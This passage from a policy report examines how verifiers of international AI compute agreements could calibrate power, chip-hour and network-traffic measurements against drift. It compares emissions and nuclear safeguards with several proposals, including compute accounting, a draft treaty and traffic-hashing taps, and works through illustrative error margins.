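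This reasoning differs from the interval formula for drift, which calculates when an estimate becomes too inaccurate. A verifier of AI computing would have to use the shorter of the two intervals to satisfy both requirements. The data centre in the first worked example needed about 23 days to reach the EU threshold, so a calibration that stayed accurate for 17 weeks would not justify waiting 17 weeks between inspections.

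A large facility could make any inspection interval impractical. At the invented figure of 1.4 picojoules per operation, chips drawing 85 megawatts, the power available to those in Meta's cluster, would perform 10^25 operations in about two days. That time gets shorter as chips become more efficient, whereas the IAEA's conversion times have changed little in decades. At such a site, the verifier would have to rely on continuous instruments for prompt warning and use inspections to investigate what had already happened. The EU threshold is also a weaker basis for setting an interval than a significant quantity of plutonium, because crossing it creates legal duties but doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

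### Where the comparisons break down

Both regimes depend on physical reference standards. Sulphur dioxide in a test cylinder is the same substance as sulphur dioxide in a smokestack, and laboratories can buy certified samples of uranium and plutonium. EPA also runs a verification programme for producers of calibration gas, and emissions tests generally don't count if the gas comes from a producer outside it.

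AI computing has no agreed equivalent. Inspectors could run a standard job with a known number of operations, but this would measure only that job's energy use, and the operator's own work might use a different number format. Even if the verifier counted operations perfectly, it would still have to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count the same as a 32-bit one.

Material accounting also works better because plutonium persists. If inspectors miss a container this year, they may find it next year, and the balance will show the error. Computing operations leave no stock to count. Saved models, logs and the chips themselves are the closest substitutes, but a finished model doesn't reveal all the computing done at the facility.

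Data centres also change faster than power plants. A power plant can go five years between tests of an emissions curve because its turbine and fuel stay much the same. A data centre could go through several software updates in the 180 days allowed for recertifying a predictive system. Formal procedures can take much longer. The Texas plant's owner asked for less frequent audits in August 2019, and EPA agreed in May 2025.

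The intervals are therefore poor guides for AI monitoring, except perhaps for testing a power meter. The envelope and the rules on changed conditions are more useful, because they limit a calibration to the conditions in which someone tested it. As soon as the operator reports new chips or a new number format, a verifier could replace its usual conversion rule with worst-case bounds until inspectors recalibrate.

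Access would still be harder than at a power plant, where a reference measurement in a smokestack takes hours and reveals few trade secrets. An inspector who counts operations may need to see the operator's code. Power plants also arrange most of their own tests, and EPA (2023) has a process for auditing their monitoring records from a desk. This arrangement suits a regulator with legal powers over a domestic company, but it protects less against an operator that behaves differently under test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests. Regulators learned of the problem after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

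## What proposed AI verification regimes say about calibration and drift

Proposals for verifying AI computing describe instruments and inspections, but they rarely specify how long a calibration should remain valid or what should invalidate it sooner. US emissions rules, by contrast, specify to the hour how long a monitor's data remain valid after it passes a test.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months, and an appendix explains how to check meter readings against an operator's declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using temporary access to the operator's code to calibrate a classifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led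 by the United States and China. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes recording all network traffic at a data centre so that the verifier can check random samples later. The treaty and Cankaya's design come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can be developed safely.

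| Proposal | Logged continuously | Audited | How often | When the activity mix changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (compute accounting) | Chip-hours, power draw or other physical readings | Declared jobs, partly by re-running them | No figure; readings must be "sufficiently frequent" | Silent on recalibration |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (temporary code access) | Power draw, network traffic and similar readings | The code behind common jobs | No schedule | Inspectors read the code again and update the classifier |
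| Scher and colleagues (article on chip use) | Total chip use at declared sites | Declared jobs, partly by re-running them | Continuous on-site checks; no interval for re-running | Silent on recalibration; chips go off if assurance is too low |
| Cankaya | Fingerprints of network traffic | Random samples of the recorded traffic | Automated checks on millions of jobs a day | New screening rules in software |

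Apart from Cankaya's design, these proposals all use power readings as evidence, and none sets an expiry date for the calibration or a test for drift.

### Three ways to balance the account

Compute accounting rules out a large hidden job if the declared jobs explain nearly all of a facility's computing. But according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, no simple measurement gives a chip's rate of computation, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

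Chips may also do more operations than a job needs. A training program can store the results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, or it can discard them to save memory and recalculate them later. An operator might therefore declare 10^25 operations for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, an example given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

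The compute-accounting appendix offers three methods. One measures the total in chip-hours and assumes that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations/(peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier deliberately assumes high utilisation. If it assumed 40% and the operator achieved 50%, the operator would finish its declared work early and have spare chip-hours that the verifier could not detect from the account.

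Another method estimates the total number of operations from power draw and multiplies the declared operations by an allowance for repeated ones:

operations accounted for = declared operations × assumed ratio of performed to declared operations

Here the cautious choice is a low ratio. A ratio of 1 allows for no repetition at all.

The remaining method also counts chip-hours, but accepts them as explained only if their physical readings match the signature of a job the verifier has checked. It can back up either of the other two methods. For training, though, the verifier can't combine the most cautious versions of the utilisation and energy methods, because one assumes the highest possible efficiency and the other assumes no repeated operations, and efficient training usually repeats some.

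### A small account with error margins

Suppose an honest operator runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second (these numbers are invented). Training takes 4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 5.76 × 10^24 operations. Inference takes the other 3.2 million chip-hours at 10% utilisation, or 1.15 × 10^24 operations. The operator declares both correctly.

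The verifier cautiously assumes utilisations of 50% and 12.5%, and its energy estimate has a 10% margin of error. The training job repeats a third of its operations, so the chips perform 8.8 × 10^24 operations in total. When the verifier compares signatures, 5% of the chip-hours fail to match. The last column shows how much hidden training could fit into the unexplained part. Where the account is in chip-hours, this figure assumes 50% utilisation.

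| Method | Estimated total | Accounted for | Room for hidden training (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours with cautious utilisation | 7.2 million chip-hours | 5.76 million | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Energy, with no allowance for repetition | 8.8 × 10^24 operations, ±10% | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.0 to 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Energy, with the repetition confirmed by an audit | 8.8 × 10^24 operations, ±10% | 8.8 × 10^24 | Up to 0.9 × 10^24 |
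| Matching signatures | 7.2 million chip-hours | 6.84 million | 0.65 × 10^24 |

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Two of the four accounts do not rule out such a run, even though the operator has hidden nothing. The utilisation method could rule one out here only if the verifier's assumptions exceeded the true figures by no more than about 10%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that cautious assumptions can make honest operators look suspicious. It suggests basing the assumed utilisation on what is achievable in practice and helping operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. For the energy method, the agreement could limit how many operations a job may repeat, but a strict limit would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally repeats no operations, so the energy method suits inference better than training.

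The unexplained part also grows with time. If the energy calibration is 10% too low every month, the error after a year exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. Random audits would correct the yearly total only if inspectors can count operations independently of the meter.

Suppose the operator then improves its software and trains at 55% utilisation while the verifier still assumes 50%. A declared run of 5.76 × 10^24 operations now takes 2.9 million chip-hours, but the verifier credits it with 3.2 million. The operator could use the difference for another 5.8 × 10^23 operations, and the account would show nothing unusual. The appendix suggests watching for a change in the physical signature, since a new algorithm may produce one. The verifier would then depend on the signature recordings to catch drift in the utilisation estimate, and those recordings may drift too.

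### What compute accounting leaves unexplained

The appendix says that declared jobs must account for a "sufficiently high fraction" of computing but gives no number. In the example, 90% would be too little, because a tenth of the facility's chip-hours could support 1.3 × 10^24 training operations at 50% utilisation. A facility a tenth of that size could leave 70% of its chip-hours for the month unaccounted for, and those hours would still not be enough for a banned run. So the required fraction depends on the size of the facility and the length of the accounting period.

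For the energy method, the appendix lists what may affect a chip's energy efficiency, including the kind of job, temperature, cooling and wear, but gives no method for calculating the efficiency from the measurements. Some of these effects are small. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The kind of job matters much more. According to the appendix, a reading may only narrow the possibilities to a list, such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of them.

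An operator may also have good reasons to run its chips inefficiently. For example, an operator that promises fast answers may process fewer requests at once, which would violate the assumption that operators maximise output. According to the appendix, the verifier might be able to recognise such cases from other measurements, or by using the service as a customer to confirm that its answers are fast.

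Non-AI work also uses chip-hours. The operator could move it to ordinary processors, or the verifier could check it from the code or by a method designed for that kind of work. If neither is possible, those chip-hours would remain unexplained.

The operator's staff could supply evidence that doesn't depend on calibration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the verifier interview employees privately and ask them to check declarations about their own work. Engineers would know about a new number format or a major software update, so interviews might reveal an unreported change that the meter can't identify. It is unclear how well this would work against a government that picks loyal staff and keeps them from learning about each other's work.

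### Labels from temporary access to code

Inspectors given temporary access to code to make reference recordings could also label those recordings by type of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the verifier could then train a classifier on the labelled recordings and use it later, including at other data centres.

Applying it at other sites saves inspections but loses part of the advantage, because the labels no longer come from the machines being watched. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that changing the Nvidia chip would do little harm if the jobs stay the same, but a second site might run different jobs or spread the same model over a different number of chips.

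Inspectors could check how well the classifier transfers by labelling readings at a few randomly chosen sites that were not used to fit it. If a verifier fits the classifier at five of 50 sites and it works at five others chosen at random, it could still fail at as many as 19 of the remaining 40, at 95% confidence.

Return visits prompted by unfamiliar readings would catch a classifier that raises too many alarms, but not one that has started to accept everything, as Kimpson's monitor did after a faulty recording, because nothing would prompt a visit. A few visits at random times would catch that failure too.

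The proposal doesn't settle how much access inspectors need, how often they may investigate alarms or how much they may see during an investigation. These limits would determine how quickly the verifier could respond to drift. If an operator introduced a new kind of work every month, inspectors would need to return every month, so their access would be recurring rather than temporary.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method's technical feasibility as high and estimates that it would take less than two years to develop. It also describes access to code for international verification as extremely costly, even if temporary access reduces the cost somewhat.

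### A treaty that switches off chips it cannot verify

The draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility. They would have to update their register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

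The register records where the chips are, but it is updated far too infrequently to track how they are used. The 10,000 chips in the worked account could reach 10^24 operations in about 56 hours at 50% utilisation. The treaty therefore requires continuous on-site verification of chip use. A technical body would choose the methods, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-runs of declared jobs. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in the United States, where the regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant and meat producers can't slaughter animals without inspectors on site.

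If the technical body decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that they stay off. Power plants with failed monitors, by contrast, can keep running and report unfavourable substitute values. The threat of a shutdown would give operators a strong reason to announce software changes in advance and help inspectors recalibrate. It could also make the technical body reluctant to admit that a calibration has expired, because doing so would shut down a valuable facility. The article gives no measure of "sufficient assurance", so that reluctance could go unnoticed.

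Facilities that matter to national security may have more automated monitoring and allow foreign inspectors less physical access. At these sites, the verifier would depend more on its instruments and have fewer chances to check them.

The treaty would also let the technical body restrict how chips operate, including their speed and the number formats they use. Scher and colleagues propose restricting number formats to help tell AI work from other work, but this could also make energy estimates more stable, since the format strongly affects the energy used per operation.

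Scher and colleagues write that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They suggest working towards it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

### Limiting the network instead of measuring the mix

Another restriction in the treaty would limit the network connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could serve users but not take part in a large training run. The verifier would then not need power calibration to tell serving from training.

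*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters as an example. In training, groups of 128 chips must regularly exchange updates to the model, which requires about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When serving users, a group only needs to receive and send text, which takes at most about 85 kilobytes a second, or 1.5 million times less. Training methods that communicate less might need only 13.1 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would be enough for text but about 100 times too low for even these methods.

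The figures are illustrative, and the limit would need updating as training methods improve. Loading the model onto a group of chips at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need brief periods of faster access, perhaps every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might not work at all. The limit also wouldn't stop training that consists mostly of inference, as some reinforcement learning does, because chips that generate text for later training need to exchange little data with other groups.

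### Cloud providers as record keepers

Earlier proposals used "compute accounting" more narrowly, to mean an estimate of how much computing a customer used on a particular cluster. A cloud provider is well placed to make this estimate because it already has the billing records and controls the host computers. The treaty mentions the basic monitoring that cloud companies already do on their customers' jobs as a possible starting point for verification.

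Cloud providers could also reduce the number of sites to inspect. Under the treaty, owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger monitored data centres and use them remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests offering tax incentives to small owners who do this and requiring large providers to report where their data centres are. Inspectors could use one calibration for more chips if more of the same kind were in one place.

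This arrangement works for a government that trusts the provider more than the customer. It offers little to a foreign government, because a provider may run its own AI models or cooperate with its home government. Cankaya assumes that, in the worst case, a government and all its domestic companies work together to deceive the verifier. A provider's readings would then need the same independent checks as any other operator's.

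### Recording all traffic and auditing samples

Cankaya would avoid most of the calibration problem by recording the data that chips receive and send. Network taps would copy the traffic on selected cables and calculate a hash of each piece. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to an isolated evaluation facility. That facility would re-run the jobs and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose.

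The operator can't change its records after learning which ones the verifier has picked, because altered data would no longer match the hash. This test has no energy factor that could go out of date, and it works the same way if a facility switches from training to inference or installs more efficient chips. The closest equivalent to recalibration is keeping exact records of software versions, settings and how requests were grouped, which the evaluation facility needs to reproduce a result.

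Random sampling is also much more effective here than with six weekly audits, which had only a 40% chance of catching a four-week violation. If one recorded job in 1,000 broke the rules, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. A million automated checks would have about the same chance if only one job in 300,000 broke the rules. These figures assume that checking a job that broke the rules always reveals the violation.

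Cankaya also argues that aggregate measures, such as total training FLOP or the shares of training and inference, would not be enough to detect covert development or use of AI. An agreement might allow only approved models, or ban the use of models for fraud or weapons, and a facility could break these rules without changing either measure. This is a strong argument against relying on power meters to enforce such rules, but a weaker one against using them to enforce a limit on training compute, where the total is what the verifier wants to know.

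*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a more developed design for such a tap, to be used on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. A passive splitter, an optical fibre part that divides the light signal, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can then confirm that only hashes leave, and neither side has to trust the other's processors.

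Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. They expect storing the traffic to cost a negligible fraction of what the data centre costs. For the complete system, Cankaya sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. This target is what he thinks governments and companies would accept, not an estimate of the actual cost.

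Much of the system doesn't exist yet. The device has run only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues note that others have built similar traffic-filtering equipment that runs at the higher speed. They leave the evaluation facility to other work and say that security specialists still need to test the design by attacking it. Re-runs don't always reproduce a model's output exactly, and the permitted differences leave some room for hidden information.

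The taps also depend on physical security, because the record is incomplete if a facility has another way to communicate. The verifier would therefore have to watch the perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters. A random hardware fault could also cause a failed match. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, and calls for an agreed procedure for finding the cause of a failed match.

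A more basic limit is that taps on the outside connections don't directly show whether hidden work took place inside the building, though they make it hard to get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues say that covering this gap requires other checks on how much the chips are used, such as taps on the internal network or accounting for the chips' throughput. They leave the internal taps to later work. Until somebody builds and tests them, a verifier checking a limit on training compute would still need power use or another calibrated proxy to look for missing computation. The calibration could be looser, though, because the outside taps would cover work that sends its results out of the building.

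### Starting now with public clusters

Researchers need long, labelled recordings to measure drift, and they would go without them while waiting for better hardware. Publicly funded computing centres could start collecting these recordings with the power, temperature and clock-speed readings that chips already report. A public centre that trains an open model has a large cluster and can share labels for its jobs. Commercial developers also have large clusters but probably wouldn't share their labels, and independent researchers can label their own jobs but have few chips.

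Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is one candidate. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips and has trained Apertus, a model whose parameters and training data are public. Alps could publish its chip readings with a label for each AI job, and centres in other countries could add theirs in the same format. A shared observatory could later compare these readings with data from external power sensors and network taps on the same jobs, and develop common measurement standards.

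Volunteers have built something similar for navigation satellites. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, outsiders had no independent way to see what was wrong. Within about two months, a group had set up its own network of receivers to track the satellites and report faults.

Galileo broadcasts its signals to everyone and publishes their format, whereas chip readings stay inside a data centre unless the operator releases them, and the operator can falsify them. The operators of greatest concern would stay out of a voluntary scheme, leaving it with the centres that worry nobody. The scheme could even do harm if a company used its participation to argue that it needed no stricter checks.

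The reply to these objections is that the observatory would study measurement methods, not certify compliance. Falsified readings are a smaller problem when the operator has no reason to cheat, and the data would show how accurate a method can be when no one is trying to defeat it. The objection that voluntary participation could replace real verification is harder to answer, because that depends on what governments later demand.

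Even one cooperative centre would be valuable for calibration. Researchers could run the long fixed-calibration test that the laboratory studies did not include, and use it to estimate the drift variance for the interval formula. They could also hide the labels for all but six randomly chosen weeks and test how well those six correct the total for the year.

The results might not apply to commercial facilities. Data from GH200 chips would not calibrate energy estimates for other chip models. A research centre probably also serves fewer users and runs more scientific simulations than a commercial AI company, so its activity mix would change differently.
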